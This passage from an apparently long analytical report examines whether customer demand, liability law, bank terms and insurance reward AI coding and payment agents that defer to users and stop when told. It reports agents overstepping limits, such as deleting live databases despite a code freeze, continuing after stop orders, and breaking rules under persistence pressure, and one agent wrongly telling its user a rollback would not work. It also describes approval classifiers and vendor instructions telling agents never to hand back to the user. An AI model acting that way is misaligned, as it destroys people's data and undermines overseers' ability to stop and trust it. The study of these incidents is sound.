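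Decisions to restrict or cancel AI projects are another sign of what buyers value. In Kiteworks' second survey, 22% of organisations that had deployed AI said they had revised, rolled back or restricted at least one deployment in the past year because of concerns about data security. This is some of the better survey evidence for the first premise, because it concerns what businesses did rather than what they worried about. But a business can restrict a product without dropping it, and can secure its data by changing permissions without changing the model. Enterprise Management Associates also found that businesses had indefinitely paused, discontinued or abandoned 30% of their agent pilots. That is weaker evidence that buyers value control, because pilots fail for many reasons, including poor results.

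### What customers did after losing data

Some of the clearest evidence on switching comes from customers whose agents destroyed their data. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, spent nine days "vibe coding" an app with Replit's agent, which wrote the software from his plain-language descriptions. Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, under which the agent should change nothing, but it deleted the live database. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and a similar number of company profiles. Fortune reported that the agent then told him a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data himself. According to The Stack, he asked on X how anyone could use the product in production "if it ignores all orders and deletes your database".

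Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, also offered Lemkin a refund, according to SFist (2025), and Tom's Hardware reports that he promised code freezes would hold in future. That promise comes closest to what the market argument predicts, because a customer complained about disobedience and the seller promised to fix it. But Replit could keep the promise by having its software block all changes during a freeze, without training the model to respect one.

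California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reports that Lemkin was using Replit again by 22 July, four days after the deletion, although he maintained that AI agents "cannot be trusted". He later wrote on SaaStr that he had built more than ten production apps by vibe coding with agents such as Replit's, that people had used the apps over 750,000 times, and that he had given a talk about it at Replit. His return is consistent with weak demand for a deferential model, because he wanted to build software quickly and recover his data, and he could do both without a more obedient agent. However, he is only one customer, and he might have reacted differently if the data had been lost permanently.

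The deletion at PocketOS on 24 April 2026 did more damage. PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that some of his customers cannot operate without the software. The disruption lasted over 30 hours, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*. The rental companies therefore bore part of the loss, although they had no say in which agent PocketOS used.

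Three suppliers shared responsibility for the deletion: Anthropic developed the model, Claude Opus 4.6, Cursor sold the coding agent built on it, and Railway hosted the data. Jer Crane accused the industry of marketing AI safety faster than it delivers it, but TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that he blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, helped to restore the data, according to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026). Crane's complaints call for a confirmation step, separate backups, narrower tokens and similar fixes, all of which would change controls outside the model. When a customer mainly blames the host, the model's developer is under less pressure to change how the model is trained.

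It is less clear whether PocketOS changed suppliers. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* says that the data was eventually recovered and "everyone is vibe coding once again". This suggests that the company did not give up on agents, but it doesn't show whether PocketOS kept the same agent, model or host.

Cases like these can understate how often customers leave, because some customers switch products without writing about it. Vanlightly describes how Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted the files of Anurag Gupta, who was only trying it out. Someone in his position can pick another tool, and the agent's developer may never learn why.

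Customers switch when a rival is visibly more reliable. In Sacra's interview *Product & Engineering leader at Replit on churn & retention*, a Replit manager recalls that early users built their apps on Replit and then moved them to Google, Amazon or Microsoft's cloud services, which offered more reliable hosting. This was one reason Replit built its own hosting service. The same pressure could apply to agents, but customers notice when a website goes down, whereas they learn little from a trial without incidents about whether an agent will overreach. A customer who loses a database to an agent and wants to switch therefore has little way of knowing whether a rival's agent would have left it alone.

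## What interruptions cost the buyer

An agent is worth paying for largely because it saves people's time, and every question it asks uses up some of that time. Suppose the database migration would take the retailer's engineer three hours by hand. An agent that does it alone saves her all three. If the agent asks 20 questions, and each takes her three minutes to read, answer and recover from, it saves her only two hours. She loses more time if she has to stay nearby so that a question asked at six in the evening doesn't wait until morning for an answer.

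A stop button takes none of the buyer's time until she presses it, so she can want an agent that halts at once when told to and also want to hear from it as rarely as possible. In the cost model above, deference cost the buyer $5 per task, all of it because the agent paused to ask.

### How people supervise a coding agent

Usage records show what buyers do about interruptions, which surveys cannot. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is an analysis of millions of interactions with the company's Claude models. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They also sampled about a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude, but could not link these into sessions. A Claude model classified the records to protect users' privacy.

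At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

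Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Users who check every action can refuse a bad one beforehand and rarely need to interrupt. With auto-approval on, they have to stop the agent while it is working. Some of the rise from 5% to 9% may therefore come from users interrupting actions they would once have refused, rather than from closer attention. Either way, these users depend more on being able to interrupt.

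Most of the interruptions were routine. In 32% of cases people wanted to supply missing context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. This supports the market argument, because a buyer who often interrupts an agent will soon notice if it doesn't stop. At a rate of 9% of turns, someone who takes 50 turns a day interrupts four or five times, whereas overreach might not occur in months. However, the software around the model can enforce an interruption, so a stop that works every day is weak evidence of the model's disposition.

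The agent also stopped on its own to ask for clarification, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it did so more often than people interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%) and less often to get approval for an action (11%). Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous and encourages other developers to do the same, though it acknowledges that Claude may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments.

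Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It did not jump when new models came out, which suggests that people were also trusting the agent with more. The typical turn stayed at around 45 seconds, and the longest turns shortened somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users doubled. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

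These figures come from one company's product, which people use overwhelmingly for software. Code is easy to test before release, so a programmer can safely look away when a lawyer or a doctor perhaps cannot. The 40% figure also describes unusually heavy users. The researchers counted only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. Such people may have been more willing to auto-approve from the start. The wider sample supports the same conclusion, however. People had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, and the classifier tended to overstate their involvement.

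### Why people approve without reading

People who click "approve" often enough stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests, up from the 93% in Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*. An attentive user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless, so a high rate does not prove that nobody is reading them. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for a whole task, so they do object when a question seems worth their time.

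A better measure of attention comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue within the session explains only part of the failure, since even fresh testers missed most of the commands. The testers were working in a test environment and had less to lose than someone working on their own code, so real users may do better.

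A permission request is worth much less when the engineer reviewing it is inattentive. Suppose, as in the cost model, that each request costs $2 of her time and a bad action costs $50,000. If she catches every bad action, a request pays for itself when the chance of a bad action is above 1 in 25,000. That threshold rises to about 1 in 3,400 if she catches 13.6% of them, and to 1 in 1,250 if she catches 5%. Asking about everything can therefore protect the buyer less than asking rarely.

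Many users had already found ways to avoid the requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses them. Almost half of command-line users of Claude Code had written rules that allowed some commands to run without a request, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything.

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, except for users who had already chosen another default. In this mode a separate automated check, called a classifier, examines each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Among real sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4%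 of those in auto mode. Users choose their own mode, so other differences between the users could explain some of that gap. Willison accepts that the classifier is better than constantly asking people, but points out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

The customers who adopted auto mode wanted fewer questions without giving up control. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer named Kai, who had started building a similar tool, says "I don't want to sit there and click approve all the time". He runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when he needs to. For work that affects other teams, such as reviewing a colleague's code, he goes back to approving each step. Anthropic chose him as an advertisement, so he is probably more satisfied than most, but his habits fit the records of use. His example also shows how a developer can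 meet this demand with an external control, in this case a classifier. Anthropic has stopped charging Pro, Max and Team customers for the classifier's computing.

### Human review as the bottleneck

An agent that asks less during the work leaves more for people to check at the end. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the pull requests each engineer merged per month. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for checking before it becomes part of the product. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of new pull requests as written by AI.

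The company reached its target after ten months. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had roughly twice as many to check. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically rose from around 19% to 84%. A typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without commenting.

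He and colleagues looked for damage and found little. The share of changes that the company later reversed fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures would miss defects that take longer to appear, and the company was unusually well placed to benefit because it set no limit on spending for AI tools. Still, a manager who sees output double without more reversals has little reason to pay for more review. Hendrycks expected oversight to fade in this way, although he expected reviewers to be bored and these were overloaded.

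*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a dispute among software developers. Some see human review as the bottleneck that keeps AI from delivering its promised productivity, while others want a human to remain accountable at every step. The company StrongDM is at one extreme and forbids human review of code in its instructions to agents. Neither side is arguing for agents that are harder to stop, and a reviewer can refuse to merge a change without the agent's cooperation.

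### Persistence as a selling point

Developers advertise that their agents need less of the customer's attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that under the old default "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". In August Anthropic promoted auto mode as a way to leave its models running for hours, and reported that business customers who use it ship about 25% more pull requests. Customers who choose auto mode may have been more productive anyway, and a count of pull requests leaves out the time people spend checking them.

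Developers also tell their customers how to make agents persist. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide*, written for an earlier generation of models, suggests instructions such as "Never stop or hand back to the user when you encounter uncertainty". Cursor, which tested GPT-5 before its release, found that the model's occasional requests for clarification created friction in longer tasks. It instructed the model to "almost never ask the user whether to proceed with a plan", because users could reject the edits afterwards. That works for proposed code changes, but not for actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email. OpenAI allows for this by advising that agents check with the user at a much lower level of uncertainty before deleting a file or making a payment than before running a search.

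OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide*, for its coding agent, counts instructions about autonomy and persistence among the most critical. It advises removing any request for an initial plan or progress updates, because these can make the model stop before it has finished. Removing them could also make deliberate stops less likely, since an engineer who receives no updates may not realise she should intervene.

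However, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes the company's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, as more likely than earlier models to ask a question when the answer could materially change the result. For customers who find this tiresome, a section on "unnecessary approval pauses" refers them to instructions that make the model persist unless an action is clearly destructive or irreversible. The guide also advertises that customers can correct the model while it works and that it "changes course when asked". OpenAI thus recognises that some customers may want fewer questions, but it still presents responsiveness to correction as a reason to buy.

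Pricing can change these incentives. OpenAI charges for its models by the token, a small unit of text, so it earns money even from a run that the customer stops halfway. Suppose another seller is paid only for completed tasks and charges $10 for a migration that costs it $4 in computing. It makes $6 if the migration finishes and loses $2 if the buyer stops it halfway, so it has a financial reason to discourage stops that a seller paid by the token lacks. But it also loses money on every task that fails, so it gains when the agent asks a question that prevents a failure. A contract could remove the reason to discourage stops by requiring the buyer to pay for the work done before stopping a run. OpenAI already advertises a lower estimated cost per task for GPT-6 Astra than for its earlier models, which encourages buyers to think in terms of completed tasks even though they pay by the token.

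### Whether an agent can ask less and still stop

The records of use show falling demand for consultation, at least for routine approvals, but no fall in demand for interruptibility. Whether buyers can get an agent that asks less but still stops when told depends partly on how developers train it. Rewarding only finished tasks discourages both asking and stopping. If a developer instead penalised unnecessary questions and scored a clean halt as highly as a finished task, the agent would have a reason to ask less and would gain nothing by ignoring an instruction to stop.

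Agents can manage with fewer questions. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on customer service tasks with simulated customers. Each question counted as one unit of the customer's attention, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to another if it was avoidable, for instance because the agent could have looked up the answer. Without a limit, agents averaged 2.84 questions per session. Capping them at one to three reduced the attention used by 36–73% and preserved 86–94% of the score for completing the task. The cap did not apply to confirmations that the company's rules required, so an agent could ask less about preferences and still get consent where it was mandatory.

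GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 gained more than twice as much from their questions, per unit of attention, as any other model. How often a model asked did not predict how much it gained. A developer can therefore please buyers by making an agent ask better questions, as well as fewer. But Zhang and colleagues imposed the cap through software rather than training, and they scored task success, so a question whose only benefit was keeping the agent in scope would have added little to the score.

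Other tests suggest this benefit is large. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, agents overreached in 0.2–4.5% of runs in software that asks before continuing, compared with 5.4–27.7% in more permissive software, although the products also differ in other ways. Agents are also poor at saving their questions for dangerous steps. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found that agents with vague instructions barely adjusted to how much damage a mistake could do. One model asked for clarification in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own coding software but only 10.5% in a rival product, where it tended to rehearse the action silently instead of telling the user it was unsure.

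*Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents behave under pressure to persist. In one of its three tasks, the agent had to shrink a store of records below its size limit, but could do so only by deleting records under a legal hold. It could always stop and report the problem. The researchers then added an instruction not to stop until the work was done, and repeated a similar one, up to six times, whenever the agent tried to give up. Across four models, the share of runs in which the agent broke a rule rose from 29.2% to 58.3%.

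The user's behaviour mattered almost as much. With the persistence instructions in place, three open-weight models, which anyone can download, broke a rule in 68.8% of runs when left alone and in 65.3% when a user said he trusted them and told them to keep going. When the user instead asked them to justify each step, the figure was 41.7%, close to the 38.9% without the persistence instructions. Asking for justifications takes up staff time, because someone has to read the answers. Having the agent keep written notes on the basis for each decision took less staff time and cut violations from 51.4% to 35.4% with no user present.

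Every task in that experiment was impossible to finish within the rules, so the rates are far higher than a buyer would see in ordinary work. Lee and colleagues also used instructions rather than training, and measured whether agents stayed in scope, not whether they obeyed an order to stop. Two other studies come closer to testing interruption. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) found that capable web agents often carried on with outdated assumptions after a user revised or withdrew a request, and *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) reports that agents often put completing the task ahead of a halt signal. Neither study trained a model to ask less and then checked whether it had become harder to stop. A developer could test this by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, penalising questions in only one, and giving both the same orders to stop.

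Even if training leaves an agent just as willing to stop, people have fewer chances to stop it when it asks fewer questions. At PocketOS, a question before the deletion would have given the user time to object. An agent that asked only before irreversible steps would rarely interrupt the buyer. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its interface for other companies' software are irreversible, which would mean about eight questions per 1,000 actions. But the agent would have to recognise those steps in advance, and the rule would not prevent it from reading a payroll file it should not open.

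## Who pays when an agent oversteps: product liability, contracts and insurance

The market argument's second premise is that liability and insurance make overreach costly to the companies that sell or deploy agents. In the cost model above, deference paid for itself only if the buyer and seller together bore more than a quarter of the losses. Courts, contracts and insurers largely determine that share and how the buyer and seller divide it. The division matters more in practice than in the model because a seller usually knows far better than a buyer how often its agent oversteps.

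### Negligence, strict liability and contracts

Someone who sues for negligence must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. The retailer's engineer may have been negligent if she gave the agent a password that opened every system in the company. A court might also ask whether the retailer had ever tested that it could stop the agent. It is harder to prove that a developer was careless, because the claimant has to show what a careful developer would have done differently in training.

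Under strict liability, an injured person has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. This suits AI agents in one respect, since outsiders rarely know how a developer trained its model. However, strict liability doesn't cover losses that an agent causes without being defective, for instance by correctly carrying out a foolish instruction.

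Contracts can override much of this between a seller and its customer. A seller may cap what it owes at the fees the customer paid in the past year, exclude lost profits, or require the customer to indemnify it, that is, cover its costs if someone else sues. Courts usually enforce such terms between businesses, with exceptions for fraud and, in many places, gross negligence. According to the security company PromptArmor's *How vendors deflect liability for AI risk*, the software company Splunk disclaims the risks of its own agents except in cases of gross negligence, defects or misconduct, while Docker requires customers to indemnify it. But a contract binds only the parties to it, so a pedestrian who never agreed to the terms can still bring her claim.

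### The EU's new rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and the old rules still apply to earlier products. Because developers replace their models every few months, the new rules should soon cover most of the agents that Europeans use.

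The Directive's definition of a product expressly includes software. A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, sells it under their own name or develops it for their own use. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that, under the preamble, courts should treat the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. Someone injured by a coding agent could therefore sue at least two parties, the company that sells the agent and the developer of the model inside it, which counts as the manufacturer of a component. If both are liable, the injured person can claim full compensation from either. If the developer is outside the EU, the importer or the developer's European representative is liable as well. A business that only uses the agent is not a manufacturer, but it can become one by substantially modifying the agent and putting the modified version into service.

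The developer of a component is not liable if the defect comes from the design of the product built around it. Suppose an agent deleted someone's files without asking because its seller had told the model to avoid checking with users, as Cursor once did with GPT-5. The model's developer could blame the seller for that instruction. The seller would reply that a good model asks before deleting files even when told to avoid questions, and a court would have to decide how much each company contributed to the damage.

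#### What counts as a defect

A product is defective if it "does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how the company presents the product, its foreseeable use, and whether it can keep learning after sale. Most people would expect an agent to stop deleting files when told to, and advertising can strengthen that expectation. OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra "changes course when asked" could count against the company if the model did not.

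Under the Directive, courts also consider whether a product whose purpose is to prevent damage failed to do so. This could apply to safety software sold alongside an agent. But a product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so a claimant cannot win just by showing that a rival's agent oversteps less often.

#### How a claimant can prove it

An agent's owner might know only that the photographs are gone. Under the Directive, if she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which for an agent would include the session's logs. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. If the company does not disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

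Courts also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the log records that the owner typed "stop" at 10:02 and the deletions continued until 10:04, that looks like an obvious malfunction. Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect. Where the technology makes proof excessively difficult, she may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

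These rules favour a claimant who gave an order that the agent ignored. If the agent's reassuring reports kept her from giving an order, the log won't show that one was ignored, and the malfunction is much less obvious.

#### Control after sale

A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. The Directive removes this defence for software that remains within the manufacturer's control, and the ability to supply updates counts as control. A developer that hosts its own model is therefore liable if an update makes the model ignore instructions to stop, or if the developer fails to supply an update needed for safety.

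A manufacturer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product, although member states may abolish this defence for some products. Developers would struggle to use this defence when an agent ignores a request to stop, because *ShutdownMod* and similar studies have already reported how often models carry on after such requests.

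#### What the Directive leaves out

The Directive compensates only natural persons, meaning human beings and not companies, and its list of recoverable damage is closed. An insurer that has paid a victim can take over the victim's claim, but it gains no wider right than the victim had. The outcomes for some losses that an agent might cause follow from that list:

| Loss | Recoverable? | Why |
|---|---|---|
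| A pedestrian's broken leg and lost wages | Yes | Injury counts, and so do the financial losses that follow from it |
| A computer its owner uses at home and for work | Yes | The exclusion applies only to property used *exclusively* for professional purposes |
| A family's photographs | Yes | Destruction of private data counts |
| Photographs their owner also uses for work | Probably not | The exclusion for professional data lacks the word "exclusively" |
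| A retailer's customer records | No | Companies cannot claim, and the data are professional |
| Money sent to the wrong account | No | Financial loss alone is not on the list |

The Directive also exempts free and open-source software that nobody develops or supplies commercially. OpenClaw, the program that deleted Summer Yue's emails, is open source, so someone with a similar loss in Europe might have to seek compensation from the developer of the underlying model instead.

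Gaps like these quickly reduce the incentive to sell deferential agents. In the bottom row of the cost model's table, buyer and seller bear a tenth of each loss and outsiders bear the rest. If outsiders could recover everything from the seller, deference would gain buyer and seller a net $15 a task. If the law lets outsiders recover only 40% of their losses, because the rest are purely financial, buyer and seller bear 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4, or 46%, and deference still gains them $4.20 a task. But if only one in five of the people entitled to claim does so, their share falls to about 17% and deference leaves them $1.56 a task worse off.

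National law may fill some of the gaps, since the Directive doesn't affect claims in contract and negligence. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, for businesses as well as individuals. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal, over the objections of some members of the European Parliament, because it foresaw no agreement. A European company whose agent wipes its database therefore has to rely on its contract and on national rules that differ from country to country. The United Kingdom still applies its Consumer Protection Act of 1987, which Parliament wrote with physical goods in mind. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, has been reviewing how the Act should treat software and AI.

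### Whether a working stop is a "reasonable alternative design"

American product liability law distinguishes badly made products from badly designed ones. An agent that ignores instructions to stop would usually count as badly designed, because every copy of the software behaves much the same. In many states, the claimant must describe a *reasonable alternative design*, meaning a practical change that would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable harm and without which the product was not reasonably safe. Courts in some states instead consider how safe an ordinary consumer would expect the product to be, which is closer to the European test.

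A working stop function is a promising candidate for a better design. It costs little and doesn't make the agent less useful, and the claimant can often point to a competitor that already has one. If OpenClaw had recognised Yue's orders to stop, many of her emails would have been saved, and its quick repair suggests that the better design was practical.

At PocketOS, however, nobody had time to object, so a better stop button would not have helped. As a civil claimant, the company would have to propose a different design and show that it would more likely than not have prevented the harm. If it proposed a confirmation step before deletions, the seller could argue that people usually click through such steps, citing Anthropic's experiment, in which testers approved most of the dangerous commands. The company would do better to propose software that blocks irreversible deletions by default,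 or a token that could not delete a live database.

The test can also justify deference where the market does not. A court that weighed all the losses in the cost model, whoever bore them, would find the deferential agent the better design. The buyer and seller would choose it only if enough of those losses fell on them.

Claimants face two obstacles in American product liability law. Courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product, although in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed. Courts also generally refuse to let a buyer use product liability to recover purely financial losses, which they leave to the contract. The AI LEAD Act, a bill Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, would remove the first obstacle by classifying AI systems as products under federal law. It would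 also restrict developers' use of contracts to escape liability.

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that it took care, that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected a similar defence from Air Canada, which suggested that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions after it misinformed a passenger about a discount. The tribunal made the airline pay. The case is weak guidance on agents because the chatbot gave wrong information rather than taking an action its user had forbidden.

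The next test of developers' liability is likely to involve users' money. *NY Enforcer Flags Product Liability Risk For AI Agent Makers* (Hill, 2026) reports that a senior New York enforcement attorney warned in November 2026 that terms of service might not fully protect an agent's makers if it mishandled a user's funds. The attorney mentioned product liability as one possible route for consumers, but they would need a way round the rule that generally bars such claims for purely financial losses. The warning therefore gives developers reason to be careful but does not establish that they would lose.

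### Banks that pass the loss to the customer

Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can browse, negotiate and buy things, in September 2026, and banks soon began rewriting their terms. The National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Citigroup refused in October to let outside agents log in with a customer's password. The three banks still allow some agents to read account data through approved connections. Wells Fargo chose to give agents access at the customer's risk.

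JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told analysts that customers who use outside agents should understand the risk. "There's a liability transfer," he said, according to More in *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable*. The bank's new agreement forbids customers to share their login details with outside services. If a customer shares them anyway, the bank can treat the agent's instructions as the customer's own, even when the agent makes a mistake or goes against what the customer asked. The agreement's effective date is 27 October according to More, but 1 January 2027 according to the National Law Review.

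JPMorgan Chase's general website *Terms of use* already contained a similar rule, under which anyone who deploys an agent on the site is responsible if it "performs unintended actions or exceeds the authority you gave it". The terms also require agents to identify themselves as AI and to stay away if the bank asks them to, so an agent there has to defer to the bank as well as its user.

Citi's terms go further, letting the bank treat a transaction as authorised even if the customer's agent leaked the password and someone else used it. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that customers take on no extra liability when they use the bank's own AI tools. Citi thus accepts the risk of tools whose design it controls, but not of those it cannot inspect.

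#### An agent that ignores its dismissal

Wells Fargo's terms come closest to addressing what happens when a customer tells an agent to stop. *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* tells customers that requests through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". *Bankerna*, an article on the Swedish business news site Realtid, adds that customers must withdraw an agent's authority themselves, keep proof that they did so and show it to the bank on request, and that they remain responsible until they have told the bank. Elaine Duffus, the Wolters Kluwer consultant, asked what happens if a customer can prove that she ordered the agent to stop and it carried on.

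Suppose a customer withdraws her agent's authority at noon, the agent moves $3,000 at one o'clock, and she notifies the bank at two. Under the terms as Realtid reports them, she bears the loss, even though she told the agent to stop. She might have a claim against the agent's developer, but the developer's terms may exclude it. If she had told the bank at noon, it could have blocked the agent. The National Law Review advises banks to make sure they can change a customer's credentials and reset the registered devices on request. These steps would end the agent's access even if the agent wouldn't stop when asked.

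The terms apply only as far as the law allows. Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its implementing rules, Regulation E, an American bank usually has to refund most of an unauthorised transfer from a consumer's account, and a contract cannot waive that right. *New Reg E Liability* (January 2026), by the law firm Dickinson Bradshaw, warned that banks might therefore end up paying for agents' mistakes. Its example is an AI ordering system that orders 260 chicken nuggets from a restaurant. Human cooks would notice the error, but another agent might fill the order and charge the customer.

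The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA), a trade group for banks, argues that this protection may not apply. A consumer who hands a payment card or login to another person can be liable for transfers she did not intend that person to make. Under Regulation E, this exception ends once she tells the bank that the person no longer has her permission, a notice similar to the one in Wells Fargo's terms. It is unclear whether an AI agent counts as a person for this purpose. If it does not, banks may have to refund some transfers even though their new terms make customers liable for them.

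#### What the banks' terms do to demand

In the cost model, the banks may have strengthened the market argument by escaping liability. When a bank refunds a customer for her agent's overreach, neither the buyer nor the seller of the agent takes the bank's loss into account, because the bank is not a party to the sale. Once the customer bears that loss herself, she has a reason to pay for an agent that stays in scope.

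She can act on that reason only if she understands the risk and can tell a careful agent from a careless one. Few people read their bank's terms, and customers learn little about rare errors from a run of correct payments. The developer, which could measure the error rate, pays nothing under the bank's terms. The market argument would be stronger if the developer offered to cover the loss, since a company with a careless agent could not afford such a promise. Meta has taken a small step towards this. Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts* reports that Muse comes with free cover for damage, loss, price drops and other problems, up to $1,000 per claim. This resembles credit card purchase protection, so it may not cover the loss if an agent empties an account.

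Developers may feel more pressure from banks blocking their agents than from lawsuits. An agent that cannot pay bills is less useful, so developers would gain from convincing banks that their agents stay in scope. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) relays an Axios report that some agents had reached customers' accounts and appeared to exceed their instructions, though Reuters could not immediately verify it. But banks also have a financial reason to keep agents out. The National Law Review notes that checking accounts pay about 0.1% interest on average, while alternatives pay 3.3–5%. An agent that moved $10,000 to one of these alternatives could raise a customer's annual interest from $10 to at least $330, at the bank's expense. By one estimate, this could cost banks $47 billion a year. Banks would face this loss even if agents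 followed instructions perfectly, so better behaviour alone may not persuade them to let agents in.

Some developers have responded by limiting what their agents can do. TechRadar reports that Google has introduced a read-only tool that lets Gemini analyse spending, and that Anthropic launched a similar one in November. Both tools prevent wrong payments, but they don't make the model more likely to follow its instructions.

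### What insurers can price

Insurance could turn rare, unpredictable losses into a regular premium that is lower for deferential agents. In the cost model, the ordinary agent causes an average loss of $25 a task and the deferential one $5. A company that gives an agent 10,000 tasks a year would face expected losses of $250,000 with the ordinary agent and $50,000 with the deferential one. An insurer that knew both figures could charge $200,000 less for the deferential agent, which would more than cover the $50,000 cost of its delays.

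An insurer that cannot tell the two kinds of agent apart has to charge everyone the same. If half its customers use each kind, it needs about $150,000 from each customer to cover its claims. A company with the deferential agent pays the same premium as its rivals but also bears the delays, so its insurance gives it a reason to switch to the ordinary agent. Insurers can pool the records of thousands of customers, which a single buyer cannot do, but records of last year's model may be a poor guide to this year's.

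Many insurers have preferred to exclude AI from their coverage. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, and the insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for some of its business policies. Insurers worry partly about many claims arriving at once. Unlike a fire, which usually damages one shop, a faulty update to a popular model could cause losses at thousands of companies at the same time.

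An exclusion makes agents more expensive to use because the company has to bear the losses itself. It does not favour deferential agents, since the company loses its cover whichever agent it buys. It may also leave victims unpaid if the company has too little money. The EU has partly allowed for this problem by requiring the Commission to report on the availability of product liability insurance when it reviews the Directive by December 2030.

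Specialist insurers take the opposite approach and inspect the product first. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, combines insurance with a certification standard called AIUC-1, which includes safeguards against unauthorised actions by agents. Such a certificate could give buyers information they can't get from a short trial. Insurers already offer discounts for sprinklers, which an inspector can see and test. They could also offer them for a stop button that halts an agent within ten seconds and leaves its data intact, or for an access token that cannot delete backups. It would be much harder for an inspector to certify that a model does not discourage people from pressing the stop button, so insurers are likely to reward external controls first.

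### Three losses and who bears them

#### A company's database

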